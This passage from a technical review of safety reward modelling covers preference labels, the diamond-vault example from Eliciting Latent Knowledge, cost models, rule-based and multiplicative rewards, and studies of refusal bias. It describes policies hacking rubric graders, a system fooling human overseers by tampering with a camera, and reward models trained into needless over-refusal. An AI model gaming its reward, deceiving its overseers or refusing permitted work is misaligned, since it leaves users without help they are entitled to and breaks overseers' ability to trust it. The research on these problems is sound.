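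Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, three older models without extensive safety training, on these comparisons to see what they would learn. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model to fit the comparisons without a separate reward model. They then tested the models on 250 safe prompts, including questions that only sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones, with 25 answers to each prompt.

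Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons almost never refused. The table gives refusal rates for models trained on the full dataset and for models trained on a filtered version that excluded prompts mentioning any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

| Model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
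| GPT-2 large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

All three models refused unsafe prompts more often than safe ones, so they did learn something about harm from the labels. But many of the refusals were confused. When asked how to terminate a contract, the Pythia model trained on the full data apologised and said it didn't understand the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from the GPT-2 model trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on helpfulness alone. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the rates in the table include confused replies like these.

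The GPT-2 model trained on the full data was also tested on another set of safe prompts about particular groups. It refused 92% of those about African Americans and 30% of those about young people. The word "young" was more common in the helpfulness data, while terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data. The filter removed only about 4% of the training examples, but it cut the GPT-2 model's refusals of safe prompts by almost a third. The Pythia model's refusals rose slightly.

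These experiments are evidence about what models learn from the labels. They do not measure over-optimisation, because they have no proxy reward and no peak. The models were also small, and a larger one might distinguish the topic of a prompt from its danger more reliably.

### Whether relative labels are enough

A defender of preference training could reply that the harmful winners (43.7%) are not a flaw, because the less harmful answer should win even when both are bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry objective needs only correct rankings of pairs, not absolute labels.

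*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves a strong version of this reply. Suppose that the preferred answer in each pair is the best of N samples according to the true reward, and that the rejected answer is a separate random sample. With unlimited data, the fitted score ranks every pair of answers exactly as the true reward does. The score is the logarithm of how much more often an answer appears as a winner than as a loser. For an answer that beats a fraction F of all samples, that ratio is

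$$N F^{N-1}$$

if there are no ties. With N = 4, an answer better than 90% of samples is 2.9 times as common among winners as among losers, and one better than half of them is only half as common. The ratio rises with F, so better answers always get higher scores, though nobody has recorded whether any of them is good.

Best-of-n needs only a correct ranking. The lack of a fixed zero matters only when a developer has to decide whether the best answer is good enough to send. If all sixteen sampled answers name a poison, best-of-n returns the least bad one, and its score alone doesn't show that it is unsafe. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows how absolute labels can supply the missing level for reward models that estimate both an average and a spread for each answer. Judging single answers against two fixed thresholds determines the overall level and scale of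 these estimates, which comparisons leave undetermined.

So the reply answers the complaint that labellers often chose between two bad answers. But the proof also assumes that the samples include every kind of answer that matters, and that the better answer always wins. The two-feature example breaks the first assumption, because no labeller compares a helpful answer with a needless refusal. If the starting policy sometimes refused harmless questions and labellers judged the results, relative labels would be enough to determine b.

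Small departures from the second assumption can do little harm if labellers' mistakes are random, as Aouad and colleagues found with noisy labels. Systematic mistakes do not average out in this way.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies errors that arise because labellers have limited attention. A vote split near 50–50 may mean that two answers are about equally good. It may also mean that one is much worse but the flaw is hard to spot. A Bradley–Terry fit treats both cases as a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, the log odds of a vote are

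$$\text{default} + \text{attention} \times \text{true difference in reward}$$

where the default is any preference that has nothing to do with the answers' true merits, such as a liking for a familiar format.

Xing gives an example in which the majority is right about every pair but the fitted ranking is still wrong. Answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Labellers easily see that B is better than C but struggle with any comparison involving A, perhaps because A is long and technical. In one version of the example, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison, with C's score set to 0, gives A a score of 0.98 and B a score of 1.11. B scores higher because it beat C by a wider margin than A did, even though most labellers preferred A to B. Collecting more votes in the same proportions would make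 the estimates more precise but wouldn't change the order.

This example can be detected in the data, because the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero if they came from one score per option, and here they add up to 2. Xing found inconsistencies of this kind, larger than chance would explain, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models. Differences in voters' tastes could also produce these inconsistencies, so they do not prove that attention was the cause.

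Some labelling errors cannot be detected from the votes. If labellers give every polite answer the same bonus, a single score per answer fits the votes perfectly and politeness becomes part of the reward. Xing proves that votes alone are not, in general, enough to separate reward, attention and default. However many votes there are, a 60% share could come from a true difference of 1 with attention of 0.4, a difference of 4 with attention of 0.1, or no difference and a bias of 0.4.

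Even if labellers are unbiased, the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better grows with the inverse square of their attention, so labellers who are a tenth as attentive must cast about a hundred times as many votes.

### Predicting the labeller instead of the harm

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the general form of this problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must take account of the tampering to predict the video correctly, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

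One could train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would supply the correct answers for simple plans that they fully understand. Two very different reporters would have the same training loss, because they agree whenever people judge correctly. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms, while the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. If a plan fooled people, only the direct translator would report the theft.

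A reward model can likewise learn to score whether an answer would do harm or to predict what a labeller would think of it. The two scores agree about the sedative but differ on the raisins, which a labeller takes for a harmless treat. As long as the training data contains no answers that labellers misjudge in this way, both fit the labels perfectly.

If such answers do appear, a reward model that copies a labeller's mistake has a lower loss than one that is right about the harm, so training favours predicting the labeller. Training on more of these labels would increase the pressure to copy. Bai and colleagues noticed mistakes of this kind in Anthropic's data. Their workers often preferred answers with broken web links, although a single click would have shown that the links didn't work.

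Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that would work even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough for them to reject a method. They do not claim that training must produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Direct translation could be the more natural solution, because the network has already worked out what is going on.

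Changing the training objective to favour honest reporting is hard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state, since a human simulator could otherwise ignore most of it. But a reporter could use that state only as a source of random numbers for choosing among the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then depend on the internal state without revealing anything the system had worked out.

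Experiments give some reason for optimism that developers may be able to extract correct information from a network even when its output is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers reading the models' middle layers could usually recover the right answer when the output was wrong. But these models had also learned to answer correctly when the name was absent. A reward model trained on labels from people who have never heard that raisins are poisonous to dogs would get a lower loss by ignoring that fact, even if it had learned it from the web.

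## The view that one learned score is the wrong form for safety

Even if a reward model used everything it had learned about harm, training would still need a way to weigh safety against helpfulness. Developers usually combine the two into one score, either by fitting a single reward model to both safety and helpfulness comparisons or by adding two separate scores. Critics think safety should instead be a limit that answers must meet, a set of written rules, or a separate judgement.

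Made-up scores for two questions show how a sum can go wrong. One user asks how to silence the neighbour's dog, and the other asks how to train their own dog to bark less.

| Question | Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, safety weight 1 | Sum, safety weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's dog | Detailed poisoning instructions | 7 | −3 | 4 | −2 |
| Neighbour's dog | Advice to complain about the noise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
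| Own dog | Training advice | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 |
| Own dog | Refusal | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

If safety has a weight of 1, the poisoning instructions win because they are so much more helpful. If it has a weight of 3, refusing to discuss dog training beats useful advice. A weight of 2 ranks both pairs correctly, but only until training produces poisoning instructions with a helpfulness score above 11. A limit on the safety score is more stable. If the developer rules out every answer with a safety score below zero and picks the most helpful of the rest, both users get the right answer, however high the poisoning instructions score for helpfulness.

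A limit also removes one reason for excessive caution. Adding a safety score to a helpfulness score rewards extra safety even when an answer is already safe, which may be why Bai and colleagues' policies recommended therapy so readily. Under a limit, an answer that is safe enough can score higher only by being more helpful.

But a limit needs a score with a fixed zero, and comparisons alone do not provide one.

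### A cost model with a zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) got the zero from an extra kind of label. Workers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as animal abuse, and marked it safe or unsafe. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to the helpfulness comparisons and a second network, the cost model, to the harm labels, with a higher cost meaning a more harmful answer.

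Suppose a labeller judges answer 1 more harmful than answer 2. Let $C$ be an answer's cost, and let $s$ be +1 if the labeller marked it unsafe and −1 if safe. The pair adds the following to the cost model's loss, where σ is the logistic function:

$$-\log\sigma(C_1-C_2)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_1C_1)\;-\;\log\sigma(s_2C_2)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, as if the labeller had also compared each answer with an imaginary one exactly on the border between safe and unsafe.

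Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit. The policy optimises reward − λ × cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, acts as a price on harm. The algorithm keeps adjusting this price:

$$\log\lambda_{\text{new}}=\log\lambda+\alpha\lambda\,(\text{average cost}-\text{limit})$$

In the last of three rounds, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and the limit was −3. With an average cost of −1, two points above the limit, one update would raise λ to 1.08. With an average cost of −4, it would lower λ to 0.96. The policy still trains on a weighted sum at every step, but the algorithm adjusts the weight, λ, to meet a limit that the developer chooses.

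Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the answers more helpful. These gains cannot be attributed to the constraint alone, because the researchers also collected fresh labels in each round and added new attack prompts from the second round on. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the constraint's effect. The extreme weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but improved the policy less than the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4.

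Separating the questions also made the labels more consistent. Workers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. The comparisons were still useful alongside the absolute labels, since harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the cost.

### What the limit leaves to the cost model

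A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give a bad answer. Nine answers with a cost of −4 and one with a cost of +5 average −3.1, which meets the limit of −3. *Safe RLHF* began with a limit on each answer but replaced it with a limit on the average, because the original was hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including one that constrains the distribution of outcomes instead of the average. Another, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), requires high confidence that the policy meets the limit. Its cost model learned from the same kind of public harm labels, so the confidence applies to the model's scores, which may differ from actual harm.

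The cost model is itself a proxy. In the third round, it correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, found that it did much worse on their own prompts. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, it rated only 94 safe, while human experts judged at least 714 safe. It seemed to react to certain words. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, the cost model rated unsafe an answer that suggested calling a locksmith or waiting. Training against such a model would teach a policy to avoid those words. Pandit and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their test may exaggerate the problem.

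They also argue that the comparisons outweigh the absolute labels. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safe-or-unsafe labels, so the comparisons could push a safe answer's score above zero. This argument is weaker, because the loss in *Safe RLHF* counts both answers' labels again in every comparison. Scores such as −1, −2 and −3 can also satisfy both the labels and the comparisons.

Their alternative trains the cost model without comparisons, on 2,500 answers with absolute labels. A fixed penalty replaces the multiplier and applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. The new cost model was far less cautious. It passed 786 of the same 1,000 answers, but the experts judged 72 of those unsafe, about one in eleven. A policy trained against it could learn to produce more of these unsafe answers.

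A limit on the average cost reduces the pressure to exploit a cost model's errors. Once the average cost is low enough, the weight λ on the cost falls, and the policy gains less from lowering the cost further. A similar limit can reduce over-optimisation of a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes Constrained PPO, which finds the proxy reward at which the gold reward stops rising and then trains the policy only up to that point. But finding that point requires a gold model, which developers do not have for true safety.

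### Two reward models and a rule for choosing between them

Meta, the developer of the Llama models, described a simpler design in *Llama 2* (2023). It fitted one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used only one of them to score each answer:

$$\text{score}=\begin{cases}\text{safety} & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag or safety}<0.15\\ \text{helpfulness} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

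The safety score runs from 0 to 1. Developers had tagged prompts that might draw out unsafe answers. Meta used two models because a single one would have to both pick the better answer and detect whether the prompt is an attack. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly more accurate than the helpfulness model, at 64.5% against 62.8%, though the helpfulness model had also been trained on some safety data. The gap was wider on helpfulness comparisons, where the helpfulness model scored 63.2% and the safety model 56.2%.

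On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold identified only 55% of the unsafe answers. If a question about the neighbour's dog had no tag and an answer naming a sedative scored 0.2 for safety, only its helpfulness would count, and a more precise dose would raise its reward. On a tagged prompt, only the safety score counts, so a careful explanation beats a flat refusal only if the safety model prefers it. A higher safety score always raises the reward there, however high the score already is. The rule therefore prevents a helpfulness score from outweighing a safety score, but it does not limit how far training can raise either score.

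Meta was aware of Goodhart's law, so it checked its policies with a more general reward model trained on public comparisons. It saw no divergence and suggested that updating the reward models between rounds had helped. Like the split-data test, this check would not reveal errors that the reward models share.

### Written rules with fitted weights

With both of these designs, a developer who dislikes how a model refuses has to collect new labels and retrain a network. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make such corrections easier. They started from a written policy that assigns each kind of request a type of response: comply, refuse briefly or, for someone considering self-harm, decline with empathy. They broke the policy into propositions that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "uses judgemental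 language" or "complies with the request".

A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true. The total reward is then

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpfulness}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpfulness}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the $\phi_i$ are mostly the grader's probabilities, and the $w_i$ are weights. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers of known quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that deserves refusal, these might be an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults and an answer with the forbidden content. Each pair adds to the loss unless the better answer leads by at least one point:

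$$\max(0,\;1+R_{\text{worse}}-R_{\text{better}})$$

Each type of response needs only about twenty weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop, and 300 prompts per type were enough. The researchers tuned the grader's instructions using just 518 answers labelled by people. The rules are much more specific than those of Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a model judges answers by general principles.

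The experiment compared this method with a reward model trained on human safety comparisons. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which policy produced them.

| Training signal | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
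| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The policy trained with rules had the higher F1 score, a kind of average that penalises imbalance. But F1 gives needless refusals and harmful answers equal weight, and the policy trained on human data was safer. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found forbidden content in 0.2% of its answers, compared with 4.0% for the policy trained with rules. A developer who cares mostly about severe harm might prefer the human data.

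The history of the human-data reward model supports both the case for rules and the view that the labels were to blame. The first version produced a policy that refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The comparisons contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, because annotators had rarely included a needless refusal among the answers to harmless requests. This imbalance was enough to cause the problem even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. Mu and colleagues fixed it by inserting refusals as losing answers, which are the comparisons missing from the two-feature example. Better labels solved much of the problem, but the researchers discovered the over-refusal only after a full run of reinforcement learning, whereas a rule against needless refusals penalises them as soon as the policy produces one.

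The corrected reward model still favoured refusal. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to it and trained a medium-sized policy, needless refusals fell by 16 percentage points. The automatic evaluation used new prompts but the same kind of grader as the reward, so it may have missed some of the grader's errors.

### How a policy exploits a grader

A rule-based reward is still a proxy, because a model has to decide whether an answer satisfies the rules. On answers that people had labelled, Mu and colleagues' largest grader was right about 94% of the time, and the next largest was right only 75% of the time.

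Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against such graders on medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. At regular intervals, three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had just begun to count as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with a weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. On a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

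A better grader therefore reduces this error, much as a larger reward model does, but it cannot supply a missing criterion. Even with the strong grader, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the original model. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. A safety policy may have fewer gaps than a list of criteria for a good medical answer, but it could fail in the same way.

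The advantage of rules over a single reward score is that developers can see what went wrong. In a third of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one, which suggests splitting such criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes another easy correction, ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each training step. Leaving out 30–50% of them worked best and made the reward harder to exploit.

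### Judging the output instead of the refusal

Rules like those of Mu and colleagues first classify the request and then reward the matching type of response. This works poorly when a request could have a good or a bad purpose. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse unsafe requests, gave full technical details when a user asked how to ignite a fireworks compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same details in more suspicious wording.

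Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores the final answer on two scales from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores:

$$\text{reward}=\text{helpfulness}\times\text{safety}$$

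An answer's safety score is 1 if it complies with the written policy, 0 if it seriously violates the policy, and in between if the violation is minor. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a safe alternative. The reward is the helpfulness score multiplied by the safety score. For the neighbour's dog, an answer that names a sedative and its dose might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, giving a reward of 0.1. A refusal that includes advice on noise complaints might get 0.7.

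The product is still not a strict limit, because an answer with a helpfulness of 1 and a safety of 0.8 would score 0.8, higher than the harmless advice. Both scores also come from models. If the helpfulness model rewards offers of alternatives, a policy could learn to attach a stock list of alternatives to every refusal.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one with the new reward, and comparing their answers to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new reward gave safer answers when the user's purpose was unclear. Elsewhere it was about as safe as the other model, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe answers to malicious requests were more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale.

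Models graded those results against OpenAI's policy, so the human evaluation is more independent. Reviewers who had not seen the policy judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%.

The remaining failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These two models differ in many other ways, but the controlled pair showed a similar shift on the ChatGPT prompts.

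Outside tests suggest the behaviour does not transfer easily. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), which tested models on images as well as text, found that the GPT-5 family gave safe partial answers more often than any other family, but on average only 7.9% of the time. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) kept the task fixed while varying the user's apparent purpose. It found that models can switch behaviour after a minor rewording, and that a general answer can still be unsafe.

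### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a single score for the whole output cannot distinguish the reasoning from the answer. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that this contributes to over-refusal. The open models they studied seldom reasoned about how a request could lead to harm, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar wanted a model to explore the harmful reading of a request and still answer safely, because this might help it tell a dangerous request from one that only sounds dangerous.

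On harmful prompts, they therefore rewarded harmful reasoning and safe answers. A moderation classifier scored both, and the reward for harmful reasoning stopped rising at 0.3. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpfulness.

The first attempt added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output. The answers soon reached the classifier's top safety score, so only more harmful reasoning could raise the total, and the reasoning kept getting more harmful despite the cap. The harmful reasoning spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful. The second attempt skipped outputs whose answers already had the top safety score, but the reasoning then became less harmful instead, because safe reasoning and safe answers tend to occur together.

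Training became stable when each part of the output received only its own reward. This is direct evidence that summing rewards can lose information needed for training, though few developers would want to reward opposite qualities in the same output.

The resulting model, SEAR, has 1.5 billion parameters. It scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resistance to attacks and willingness to answer harmless requests, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for a reward on answer safety alone. The measure is a quadratic mean, which gives unbalanced models relatively high scores. A model that resisted every attack by refusing every request would score 0.71.

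Kim and Kumar also tested an attack that writes the first sentences of harmful reasoning for the model. On one set of prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.894 for the summed reward and 0.869 for the reward on answer safety alone. These scores came from the same moderation classifier that supplied the training reward, so over-optimising the classifier may explain some of the difference.

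## Whether reward models score harm or the language of refusal

Training that rewards the reasoning and the answer separately still needs a classifier to judge whether the answer is safe. Cost models and graders make a similar judgement. Explanations of over-optimisation differ on whether safety labels teach these models to recognise harm or only to recognise refusals.

Before any policy trains on a reward model's scores, researchers can test whether the model scores harm or the language of refusal. They can change only the refusal language in an answer and compare the scores. Harm depends on what the answer gives the user, so a measure of harm should stay the same.

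### An apology added to an unchanged answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as judges of safety. Specialists in safety labelling wrote 576 prompts on topics such as misinformation and self-harm, and various models answered them, giving 2,303 pairs of answers. Given a pair, a judge chose the safer answer or declared a tie.

In the simplest version, the judge compared an answer with the same answer plus an apology. The apology did not make a dangerous answer any safer, so the correct verdict was a tie. The middle column of the table gives the net preference for the apologetic copy, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. In a more realistic version, the two answers came from different models, and the researchers added the apology to every answer from one of them. The last column shows how many percentage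 points this added to that model's share of wins.

| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Shift on realistic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
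| Command R | −49 | −8 |

When two answers differed only in that one included an apology, GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic one at least 97% of the time. This test exaggerates the problem, because even a tiny bonus for apologising can decide every comparison when nothing else differs. When the answers also differed in content, the apology changed far fewer verdicts, and for Mistral Large it hardly mattered. A shift of 15 points is still large, since it would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 65%.

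Not every judge had this bias. Command R Plus ignored the apology in both tests, and the smaller Command R penalised it. Both models were developed by Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work. Larger models were not reliably less biased. On realistic pairs, the smaller model in a family was usually more biased, but with near-identical copies, Llama 3 70B favoured the apology more than Llama 3 8B did.

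Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. These judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62–71% of pairs, and the larger models generally agreed more often. Judges that agreed with people more often were not more resistant to the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80% of the safe answers in a test set contain an apology, a judge that only looks for apologies will agree with people most of the time.

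RewardBench 2 is a widely used test of how well reward models pick the better answer. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that nearly every answer with an apologetic refusal in the test's safety questions was the preferred one. The odds of being preferred were 161 times higher for these answers than for answers without such refusals. A high score on these questions therefore does not show whether a reward model recognises harm.

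Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested panels of judges that vote. The best panel combined Command R Plus with two judges whose other biases partly cancelled out. It was much more robust than most single judges, but an apology in an answer still affected its verdicts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking judges narrower questions, such as whether an answer contains misinformation, which is close to what rule-based rewards do.

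These judges are general-purpose language models from 2023 and 2024, not reward models. They were given a written question about safety and had not been trained on safety labels for this task. Their bias matters for reward models mainly because developers use such judges to produce labels, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn the same bias.

### Ten thousand refusals with the same label

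The labels can favour refusal even when they are all correct. WildGuardMix is a public dataset for training safety classifiers, which mark single answers as harmful or unharmful. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) counted 21,286 answers to harmful prompts in this dataset. Of these, 10,651 were refusals, all labelled "unharmful". Another dataset, GR-Train, had 19,750 refusals of harmful prompts, of which only 114 were labelled "harmful".

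Developers of safety datasets tend to get harmless answers from models with safety training, which refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models without it. As a result, hardly any answer in these datasets both refuses a request and does harm.

A classifier could label every refusal harmless and check only the other answers for harmful content. This shortcut would never cause a mistake on the harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, and it would be easier than checking refusals for harm as well.

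Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these datasets rely on refusal wording when they judge harm, and that classifiers trained on more varied safe answers rely on it less. The more varied dataset, Aegis2, includes 5,200 generated answers that decline in different ways, such as explaining the danger, offering other help or moving the conversation to a safer topic. The comparison isn't controlled, because the classifiers also differ in size and base model, but the result is what we would expect if the gap in the labels were the cause.

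The same comparison also gives some support to the estimation view. In three families of classifiers with two sizes, the smaller one generally relied more on refusal wording. A larger network may detect the content of an answer well enough to rely less on this shortcut, though its labels still don't penalise the shortcut.

### Which features the score rewards

The comparisons that reward models learn from often include some about helpfulness, which could teach the models not to reward needless refusals. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti et al., 2024) examined what one reward model had learned from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. It compared two versions of a 435-million-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project. The earlier version was trained on three datasets about answering questions, summarising and following instructions, and the later one on these plus Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons.

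GPT-4 Turbo tagged every text for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, refusal, eloquence and positive tone. Revel and colleagues then fitted the equation

$$\text{score} = \text{constant for the prompt} + \sum_f \beta_f x_f + \text{error}$$

where $x_f$ is 1 if the text has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise. Each $\beta_f$ estimates how many points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

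Before the reward model was trained on Anthropic's data, it scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text. Afterwards it scored harmless text 2.09 points higher, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means an 89% chance of winning the comparison. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model also rewarded refusal more after training, but the five features that Revel and colleagues list as the main influences on the score include harmlessness and not refusal.

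On this evidence, the reward model had learned much more than the language of refusal, but the tags may overstate how much. An earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo was the judge that nearly always preferred the apologetic copy. If the tagging model also mistook apologetic answers for harmless ones, some of the 2.09 points would be due to the language of refusal. Revel and colleagues warn that some tags changed when a different model assigned them.

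They also looked at where the reward model still disagreed with people:

| Ranking of the pair before and after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sides with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong before, right after | 26% | 74% |
| Wrong before and after | 18% | 34% |
| Right before, wrong after | 8% | 47% |

The last column excludes the 73% of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo's tags favoured neither answer. After training, the reward model still ranked 26% of pairs differently from the human labellers, even though it had been trained on those pairs. Where the reward model had disagreed with the human label throughout training, GPT-4 Turbo's tags usually did too.

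One explanation is that many of those labels are mistaken or close to arbitrary. This would fit with Chehbouni and colleagues' finding that the preferred answers in the harmless half of the same dataset were often harmful or confused. In that case, a reward model that ignores some of these labels may be a better measure of safety than the labels are. Alternatively, the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may share a bias, perhaps because both learned from similar web text.

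Surface features still had some effect. Revel and colleagues had a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style without changing their meaning, and the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly fell from 74% to 71%. Among the features they tracked, only changes in tone had a statistically significant effect. When the preferred answer became less positive, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13%.

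*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested refusals more directly by scoring different answers to the same question. For each of 45 questions that could have an innocent or a malicious purpose, GPT-4o wrote a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a refusal that suggested a related topic, a general answer with no usable detail, and a full answer. The six scorers, which included GPT-4o as a judge, tended to undervalue the general answer and often favoured flat or explained refusals.

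The general answer is designed to contain nothing that would help someone do harm. A reward model that scored only harm should rate it about as highly as a refusal, and one that also scored helpfulness should rate it higher. The higher scores for refusals therefore suggest that the reward models give a bonus for refusing. In a separate study with 480 participants, general answers drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. But the participants' approval doesn't indicate safety, because they liked full answers best even when playing a user with bad intentions.

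### Inside a reward model

Both of these studies use a reward model's scores to infer what it has learned. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead looked at the activity inside the network. They trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, some from WildGuardMix. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents this activity as a combination of at most 64 features from a set of 16,384. Many of the features respond to a recognisable theme.

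To find those that matter for safety, Shi and colleagues added up each feature's activity on the preferred answers, $h^+$, and on the rejected answers, $h^-$, and calculated

$$s = \frac{h^+ - h^-}{h^+ + h^- + C}$$

The constant $C$ keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. A feature with $s$ far from zero separates preferred from rejected answers. GPT-4o rated the leading features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 with the top rating.

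Some of the features respond to harmful content, such as insults or instructions for hacking. Others respond to refusal, whether or not it is needed. One of these was active both when an answer declined to help rig online opinion polls and when an answer declined to explain how to make an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The labels counted the second refusal as the worse answer. A feature supposedly about avoiding stereotypes responded to an answer that refused to say how a writer could "poison the atmosphere" in a story.

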